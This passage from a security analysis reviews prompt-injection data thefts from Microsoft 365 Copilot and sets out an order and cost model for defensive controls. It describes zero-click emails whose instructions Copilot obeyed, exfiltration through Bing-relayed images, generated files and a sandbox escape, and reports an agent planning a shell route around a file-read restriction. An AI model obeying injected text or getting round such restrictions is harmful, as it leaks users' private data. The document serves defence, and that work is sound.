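Copilot's allow-list also covered pictures from LinkedIn, icons from Microsoft's app-building tools, and storage in Microsoft's clouds for China and the US government. Before removing an entry, an engineer has to find out which features depend on it. Taler recommends checking every allow-list for sites that can be made to contact an address that a stranger chooses.

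### ReLeak and its three exits

Cato Networks bought Aim Security in September 2025, and Aim Labs became Cato AI Labs. *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026), published on 3 December 2026, describes the team's next three thefts from Copilot. Each began with an email that the victim never had to open, and Copilot again followed the email's instructions after an ordinary question.

Faisal (2026), in *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief*, reports that Microsoft's injection defences failed to block any of the three. Punto Informatico's *ReLeak* explains that instructions that looked like legitimate requests could deceive Copilot, although it did not carry out blunt commands. The classifier therefore still had its old weakness after more than a year of changes. Ravia says Copilot ran on GPT-4 at the time of EchoLeak. Microsoft has presumably moved to newer models since, but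 any improvement was not enough to stop these emails.

The first exit was the image that Bing relayed. As before, the browser loaded it automatically from Copilot's answer.

The second was a Word, Excel, PowerPoint or PDF file that the email made Copilot create. The file contained a link with private data in its address. Copilot saved it to the company's online storage, where Microsoft's software processed it in the background and followed the link. *Письмо даже не нужно открывать*, a 2026 report by the Russian news site SecurityLab, says that the data left between one and eight minutes after the conversation ended, even if the user never opened the file.

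Controls on Copilot's displayed answers could not have stopped this theft, because the request didn't come from the user's browser. Microsoft could have stopped it by removing outside links from generated files before saving them, or by preventing the background software from contacting outside servers. If Microsoft removed the links, users would lose the sources in their documents. If it blocked the background software's outside connections, users might lose link previews or similar features, but the block would also cover files that Copilot didn't write.

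The third way to get data out was through the isolated environment where Copilot runs Python programs. Microsoft guaranteed in its documentation that no network traffic could enter or leave this environment, but the researchers got around the block and sent private data directly to an outside server. Check Point had found a similar hole in ChatGPT's code environment, so two large vendors have now been wrong about how well these environments are isolated. A team can't tell from documentation whether a network block covers every route out.

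SecurityLab adds that agents built with two other Microsoft tools, Agent Builder and Copilot Studio, can use the same code interpreter. Researchers have not confirmed that those agents were vulnerable.

On 6 August 2026, *Breaking the M365 Copilot Sandbox with ChatMate* (Lahav, 2026) described another escape from this environment, which began with a malicious document and gave the attacker continuing control of the victim's chat. The attacker could send a prompt, read Copilot's answer and decide what to ask for next, which makes it much easier to find valuable data than writing all the instructions in advance. This escape and ReLeak may have used different weaknesses.

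Cato's researchers also directed AI agents to write test cases, analyse Copilot's refusals and adjust the next attempts. This kind of adaptive attack beat most of the defences tested by Nasr and colleagues, and it no longer takes a large team. A vendor should therefore expect outsiders, including attackers who won't report what they find, to test each repair quickly and thoroughly.

### How long the repairs took

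Cato reported the three ReLeak flaws between 29 July and 20 August 2026. Pixel Magazine's *Três ataques zero-click ao Microsoft 365 Copilot já foram corrigidos* (2026), which draws on a report by the news site BleepingComputer, gives the repair dates as 17 September, 11 November and 15 November. Faisal matches each date to a flaw. The table gives a range of days for each ReLeak repair because the reporting dates span three weeks.

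| Flaw | Reported | Fixed | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak: image relayed by Teams | January 2025 | May 2025 | About 4 months |
| SearchLeak: image relayed by Bing | Date not given | Early June 2026 | Unknown |
| ReLeak: code | 29 July to 20 August 2026 | 17 September 2026 | 28 to 50 days |
| ReLeak: generated files | 29 July to 20 August 2026 | 11 November 2026 | 83 to 105 days |
| ReLeak: image relayed by Bing | 29 July to 20 August 2026 | 15 November 2026 | 87 to 109 days |

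Microsoft fixed the image flaw last, although blocking images is usually the smallest job of the three and other vendors have done it in days. Severity may explain the order. Microsoft rated the code flaw critical, and its score on the standard ten-point scale rose from 7.4 to 8.6 after a review. The scores for the other two flaws were not yet public when Cato published. Microsoft may also have wanted to keep Bing images working in Copilot, which would have required changing how the two products interacted, not just deleting an entry from the CSP.

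Blocking images is fast in the sense that it takes little code, but in a large product the change may have to wait for other teams, tests and a staged release. Superhuman stopped the known attack in three days because it switched off the vulnerable features first and repaired them later. Microsoft could in principle have removed all images from Copilot's answers while it worked on Bing, though users would have lost some charts and pictures for a few months. It may have taken partial measures before the final dates, as it did with EchoLeak, where the first repairs came in April 2025 and the full one in May.

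Copilot's customers could do little to shorten the wait. Microsoft makes these repairs on its own servers, so every customer gets them at once without installing anything, but no customer can get them early. Ravia knew of no administrator setting that would have prevented EchoLeak. Companies can at least block Copilot from accessing their most sensitive files.

### Has too little changed?

Cato's researchers conclude that "too little progress has been made" since EchoLeak, but they have a commercial reason to say so because Cato sells security products for AI systems. Ravia's EchoLeak post also ends by recommending the firm's own guardrails, without giving test results for them. If those guardrails work by recognising attacks, they could fail in the same way as Microsoft's classifier.

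Microsoft accepted the reports and repaired the flaws, so the evidence that they existed doesn't depend on Cato's opinion. Other researchers also found leaks in Copilot between EchoLeak and ReLeak. BeyondMachines' *Microsoft 365 Copilot vulnerability enables data theft through malicious Mermaid diagrams* (2025) describes a theft of recent company emails through the code that draws diagrams, which also relied on deceiving the user. Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON* covers another flaw, CVE-2026-24299.

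Microsoft must have known about the problem. According to Embrace The Red, Microsoft was the first vendor to acknowledge and address data theft through images, after Rehberger's report in 2023. Zenity Labs, which also sells AI security products, pointed out in 2025 that researchers had known the techniques used in EchoLeak for one to two years.

The layers made attacks harder to develop. In 2023 an attacker needed little more than an image in the chatbot's answer. By 2025 the attack had to get past a classifier, a filter and a CSP, and the two 2026 attacks that sent data through Bing also needed a relay. The layers probably also stopped many cruder attempts that nobody wrote about. Microsoft fixed EchoLeak, SearchLeak and ReLeak before their discoverers published them.

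But the layers did not meet Microsoft's aim that an injection should do no harm even if it gets past the defences. In EchoLeak, SearchLeak and all three versions of ReLeak, the model followed the attacker's instructions and private data reached an outside server. Copilot had no final control that covered every route by which data could leave, and new features kept adding routes. Once Copilot could write files and run code, data also left by those routes, where a stricter rule for images could not protect it.

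Cato's conclusion is therefore fair when applied to the exits. Microsoft closed the routes that researchers reported, but left Bing available as a relay after EchoLeak had shown the danger. Nobody has measured how often attacks on Copilot fail, so it would be an exaggeration to say that companies using it were no safer in 2026 than in 2025.

Nobody has reported a real attack that used any of these flaws. According to SiliconANGLE's *Aim Security details first known AI zero-click exploit targeting Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025), Aim published EchoLeak only after Microsoft had fixed it. Criminals would therefore have had to discover the flaw themselves, which is much more work than sending a conventional phishing email.

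No attacks are known, but a victim would have had little chance of noticing one. The user saw an ordinary answer or perhaps a broken image. In the thefts through Teams, Bing and the generated files, the victim's company network showed only traffic to Microsoft, whose servers contacted the attacker. Microsoft is better placed to look for such requests in its own records. Ravia says Microsoft confirmed that EchoLeak had affected no customers, and Faisal reports that Microsoft says the same of ReLeak. Cato also knows of no affected customers, though it can't see Microsoft's records.

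## In what order should a team add the controls?

Each data theft from Copilot went through an outbound channel that Microsoft had left open, so a team should start by finding the outbound channels in its own product.

### A working order

1. List every channel. This covers every tool the model can call and every program that displays, stores or forwards its output.
2. Close the channels that users would hardly miss, such as outside images, link previews and tools nobody uses.
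3. Restrict the channels that users need. For example, an allow-list can limit web requests, and the assistant can ask before it emails someone new.
4. Cut access to data that the task doesn't need.
5. Add detection for the attacks that could still succeed.
6. Redesign any part of the product where untrusted text, valuable data and an open channel have to coexist.

The list in step 1 is usually longer than a team expects. OWASP (2026), a non-profit that publishes free security guidance, released a new edition of its guide to the ten main risks for LLM applications on 3 August. Respan's *OWASP LLM Top 10* (2026), a summary by a company that sells security tests, lists tool-call arguments, logs and even response times among the places where private data can leak. A team needn't block all of these, but it should know who can read them.

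Steps 2 and 3 come before detection because ordinary code can enforce them no matter how the attacker words the injection. They pass the independence test only when they cover every channel, and step 4 limits the damage if the team has missed one. In step 5, a detector can then focus on outside text that the assistant reads shortly before it sends something out. David C also recommends logging tool calls and responding to failed ones, because attackers usually have to refine an attack and their failed attempts may reveal them.

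A team has to return to step 1 whenever it adds a feature, because a new feature can create new ways for data to leave the system. Copilot gained two when Microsoft let it write files and run code.

### What each control costs

In the table, M marks a measured figure and E marks an estimate for a small team that controls its own display code and tools.

| Control | Time to deploy | Running cost | Lost function | Channels that remain |
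|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block outside images | Days of work (E); vendors took from 3 days to about 8 months after a report (M) | Almost none (E) | Outside pictures | Links, previews, tool calls, files, code, covert channels |
| Remove outside links | Days of work (E); Amazon took 25 days (M) | Almost none (E) | Clickable sources | Everything except the displayed answer |
| Allow-list for outgoing requests | 1 to 4 weeks (E) | A few hours of review a month (E) | Open-ended web research | Listed sites that relay data; software the list doesn't govern |
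| Narrower data access | 1 to 4 weeks (E) | Low (E) | Tasks completed fell from 68% to 58%, possibly by chance (M) | All, for the data still in reach |
| User approval | 1 to 2 weeks (E) | 33 seconds per decision (M) | Unattended work | Actions that need no approval, and bad requests that users approve |
| Detector | Days to connect, weeks to tune (E) | About a quarter of a cent per item for an LLM judge, plus review of alarms (E) | 0% to 5% of harmless emails flagged (M) | All, for attacks it misses |
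| Separated models with data-flow rules | Months (E) | 2.7 to 2.8 times the tokens (M) | Tasks completed fell from 84% to 50% (M) | Displayed images and links, unless the rules cover them; covert channels |

Alhindi measured the effect of narrow permissions, Hossain and colleagues timed the approvals, and Abdelnabi and colleagues counted the false alarms. The token figures come from a test of CaMeL, and the fall from 84% to 50% comes from a test of FIDES. Microsoft names delay, false positives, complexity and upkeep as drawbacks of layered defences but gives no figures for them. A team therefore has to measure most of these costs on its own product.

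### An email assistant with 1,000 attacks a year

This example uses made-up numbers to show how the controls interact. Suppose an email assistant faces 1,000 injection attempts a year, and the model follows the injected instructions in 200 of them. In 160 of these, the attacker tries to steal data only through images. In the other 40, the attacker switches to any open channel. A detector stops 90% of the image-only attacks but none of the others, because attackers who can switch channels also know how to make an email look harmless.

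| Controls | Thefts by image-only attackers | Thefts by attackers who switch | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| Detector | 16 | 40 | 56 |
| Image blocking | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| Image blocking and detector | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| Every channel closed | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The detector prevents 144 thefts when it is the only control, but it prevents no additional thefts once the team blocks images, because the block already stops every attack the detector catches.

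### When detection should come first

The result depends heavily on what share of the 40 attackers who switch channels the detector catches. If that share is q, 16 + 40(1 − q) thefts remain, compared with 40 for image blocking, so the detector does better when q is above 40%.

| Share of the 40 that the detector catches | Image blocking alone | Detector alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40 | 56 | 40 |
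| 40% | 40 | 40 | 24 |
| 90% | 40 | 20 | 4 |

Suppose there are A image-only attacks and B attacks by people who switch to another route when images are blocked. If the detector misses a share m of the first group and catches a share q of the second, it leaves fewer thefts than image blocking when qB is greater than mA. With 100 attacks in each group and m at 10%, the detector needs to catch more than 10% of the second group. If it catches none of that group, it can't leave fewer thefts than image blocking, whatever the sizes of the two groups.

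q is probably low against a patient attacker, because the adaptive attacker in Nasr and colleagues' tests usually beat even PIGuard. That attacker could try hundreds of times and see the detector's scores. A criminal who sends one email to thousands of people has neither advantage, so q could be much higher for mass attacks.

Detection should also come first when the team can't close the channel quickly. Suppose connecting the detector takes one week and blocking images takes 13 weeks, about as long as Microsoft needed to close the last Bing route in Copilot. Over the first year, image blocking alone would leave 80 thefts, and the detector alone would leave 59. Adding the detector in week one and image blocking in week 13 would leave 47. With these numbers, image blocking is the better single choice only if the team can finish it within about six weeks. A company that buys its assistant from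 a vendor may have no control over the display, but it can often scan incoming mail.

Detection is also the better start against attacks that need no channel, such as the email with false payment details.

### Why the last channel looks worthless

Suppose the assistant has three channels: images, clickable links and a web tool. The team tests each control alone. Blocking images prevents 160 thefts and the detector prevents 144. Removing links prevents none, because the 40 attackers who would use them switch to images or the web tool. Closing the web tool also prevents none. If the team then adds the two controls that prevented the most thefts, image blocking and the detector, it still has 40 thefts a year.

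If the team closes the channels one after another instead, the yearly total falls from 200 to 40, stays at 40, and then falls to zero. Whichever channel the team closes last appears to account for the final 40. The second closure appears to achieve nothing, so a manager who watches only the number of incidents might cancel the work just before the closure that would bring it to zero.

The Shapley value, a method from game theory for sharing credit in such cases, averages a control's effect over every order in which the team could add it. Of the 200 thefts that the three closures prevent, it assigns about 173 to images and about 13 each to links and the web tool. This is fairer than a score of zero, but removing links alone still wouldn't prevent 13 thefts, so the team should budget for the remaining channels as one project.

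In a real product, closing only links or only the web tool would probably help a little. A link leaks data only if the user clicks it, so closing the web tool would reduce the number of successful attacks. The estimate of zero thefts is also optimistic because the team may have missed a channel. If there is a 20% chance that one remains and all 40 attackers would find it, the team should expect an average of eight thefts a year. Reducing the data the assistant can reach would make those thefts less serious.

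### A plain chatbot

For a chatbot that answers questions about uploaded files and has no tools, the team can stop after step 2 if it removes outside images and links everywhere the answers appear. A detector would then help mainly against misleading answers, and separating the models would add little.

If users need links to sources, the model can cite a document by number and ordinary code can insert its address from the team's records. An attacker could still make the model cite the wrong document but couldn't write private data into the link.

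A team that gives the chatbot web access needs a rule for outgoing addresses before launch, such as one that accepts only addresses from the user or a search.

### An email assistant

Blocking images is also the first step for an email assistant, but data can usually leave in other ways too. The team can have the assistant save drafts for the user to send, or let it send automatically only to people the user already writes to. If the assistant has a web tool that few people use for email, the team can remove that tool.

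The team should also look for functions that turn a small leak into a large one. Willison points out that Microsoft's OneDrive can create download links that need no login. In the attack on Copilot Cowork, leaking one such link would have let an attacker download a whole file. A limit on how much text can leave would hardly help, so stopping the assistant from creating these links is safer.

Next, the team can give the assistant only the messages each task needs. Detection matters more here than in a plain chatbot, because anyone can email the user and some of the resulting frauds work without a way to send data out. If the assistant has to use private mail to answer strangers automatically, the team has reached step 6 and needs separate model runs for outside email and a check on each recipient.

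### A coding agent with network access

A coding agent needs the network to install software and read documentation, and it can often run any command. Closing every channel would make it much less useful, so for this kind of agent step 4 comes first.

Willison recommends giving coding agents only credentials for non-production accounts with strict spending limits, so that a stolen key does limited damage. Asking the agent not to open files that contain keys is a poor substitute for limiting the keys or storing them elsewhere. Google's Antigravity refused by default to open files listed in a project's .gitignore, which usually names files that shouldn't be shared. In PromptArmor's test, the model identified that this restriction applied to its file-reading tools and generated a plan to read the access keys with a shell command instead.

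Egress control comes next, and it should apply to the whole machine or container so that it covers every command. The team still has to choose the allow-list carefully. In January 2026, PromptArmor got files out of Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, by the same route as the Claude Pirate attack, because Anthropic's API was on the default list. A team can also download the software a project needs before the agent starts, then turn the network off while it works.

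Detection is a weak first choice for this product. Willison describes an attack by Zenity Labs on the programming tool Cursor, in which a customer's support email automatically became a Jira ticket. When a developer asked Cursor to deal with the ticket, hidden instructions told it to find an access key but used a harmless made-up name for the key. Models often refuse to steal keys, but the made-up name got around this at least some of the time. Cursor's developers called the problem a known issue and advised users to connect only to sources with trusted content, which would rule out tickets written by customers.

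Newer models resist prompt injection better, but that doesn't justify leaving production keys where the agent can read them. Frequent approval requests are unlikely to protect those keys, since Claude Code users approve nearly every request.

For the most valuable code, one agent without keys or network access can read bug reports and web pages. It can then pass only restricted answers, such as a file name and line number, to a second agent.

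### What the official advice puts first

Microsoft, OpenAI, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and OWASP all advise teams to plan for injections that succeed, but they prioritise different controls.

The NCSC's advice is closest to the order above. David C starts with making sure that developers know about the problem, followed by secure design, techniques that make injection harder, and then monitoring. He warns against filters that block known phrases, because an attacker can always find another wording. He also repeats a rule from a discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model reads text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. An assistant reading a stranger's email would then have no access to the user's other mail. This would prevent the theft, but the assistant couldn't use earlier messages to write a reply.

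David C adds that if the remaining risk is too high, a language model may be the wrong tool. A company that sells AI assistants has less reason to say this than a government agency does.

In May 2026 the UK's NCSC and its counterparts in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the US published joint guidance on AI agents. NCSC New Zealand's *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services* (2026) covers design, development, deployment and operation. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use* reports that the agencies warn against giving agents overly broad access to data and tools, and that agents may act faster than people can review. Both warnings are reasons to cut agents' access rather than rely on human approval.

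Microsoft gives detection a larger role. It considers no single defence sufficient and recommends combining deterministic and probabilistic controls. Where these leave a gap, it asks for the user's consent. This approach probably reflects its products. Copilot has to read outside email and is more useful with links and pictures, so Microsoft can't block every route by which data could leave without removing functions that customers want. Microsoft also has to deal with unwanted actions, and it sells a detector.

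Microsoft's approach depends on thorough repairs. The company says it addresses the general class of flaw behind each report, including variants. But Bing stayed on Copilot's allow-list for over a year after EchoLeak, which suggests that this is hard to do in a large product.

OpenAI is more doubtful about detection. It says filters between an agent and the outside world usually miss fully developed attacks, because spotting one is as hard as spotting a lie, often without the necessary context. It advises developers to ask what limits they would put on a human in the same job.

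ChatGPT's default settings leave many channels open but check what goes through them, and OpenAI offers the strictest limits only as an option, called Lockdown Mode. Willison infers from this option that the defaults don't reliably stop a determined attacker. He quotes OpenAI's security chief, Dane Stuckey, who says the mode is for people whose identity, work or data puts them at higher risk. OpenAI's *Elevated Risk labels* acknowledges that the industry hasn't yet fully addressed the dangers of some network features. OpenAI's choice makes sense for a general assistant, because under stricter defaults most users would lose live browsing to prevent an attack they may never face. A company whose assistant reads medical or legal files has less reason to copy these defaults.

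OWASP now agrees closely with the NCSC. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, OWASP advises teams to assume that attackers will eventually get past the model's defences, and to limit what the model may do and what its output may reach. According to SC Media, OWASP's earlier advice was that isolating and labelling outside text in the prompt was one of the best defences. In the Silent Egress experiment, such labels had no effect on their own.

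OWASP's ranking is a poor work plan because it ranks risks, not controls. Unsafe handling of a model's output fell from fifth place to tenth in 2026, so a team that worked down the list might leave the display filter until last, even though it is often the cheapest fix.

Respan explains that community votes made up three quarters of the ranking and recorded incidents one quarter. On incidents alone, prompt injection would have dropped out of the top ten. OWASP says this is because teams already work hard to stop it, so fewer successful attacks reach public databases. Another possibility is that criminals still find ordinary phishing easier. If so, a cheap image filter is still worth having, but a redesign that takes months needs a stronger justification, such as unusually valuable data.

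### The case for starting with the architecture

Some engineers would put step 6 first. O'Reilly's *Beyond Prompt Injection* recommends checking every action an agent proposes against a fixed outside policy, and calls this principle "simple to state and hard to retrofit". Microsoft likewise advises teams to assess the risk while they design the interface, prompts and system, not afterwards.

Adding controls to an existing product takes a lot of work because its features have come to depend on the open design. The team has to write labels and rules for each tool and work out which functions will break. Users also notice when an assistant that used to finish a task starts to ask for approval. Controls are easier to add to a new product, which has few tools and no users with established habits.

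Patches can also delay the redesign. In the email example, blocking images cuts thefts by 80%, and the remaining 40 may no longer seem urgent. Each patch removes the public demonstration that had put pressure on the company. David C fears a repeat of SQL injection, which researchers first described in the 1990s. Attacks peaked around 2010, after many websites had come to depend on unprotected databases, and safer defaults came only after a decade of breaches.

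A patch doesn't always have this effect. When researchers used an expired domain on Salesforce's allow-list to steal data, Salesforce corrected the list. It then added a general control that stops its agent from creating links to untrusted domains, as Willison describes.

Starting with the architecture also has drawbacks. If a redesign takes six months and the team adds no other controls in the meantime, attackers will steal data through the email assistant 100 times. Blocking images in the first week would reduce that to about 23. The team also can't know at the start which tasks people will want, so its data-flow rules could block many of them.

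A team with an existing product would do better to close the easy channels now, set a date for the redesign, and add no outgoing tools until then. If a new product will combine strangers' text, valuable data and outgoing actions, the team should choose the architecture before building any tools.

A team that isn't ready for full separation can make it easier to add later by sending every outgoing request through one piece of code and recording where each piece of text came from. The team can then enforce an allow-list in that one place and use the recorded sources to assign data-flow labels.
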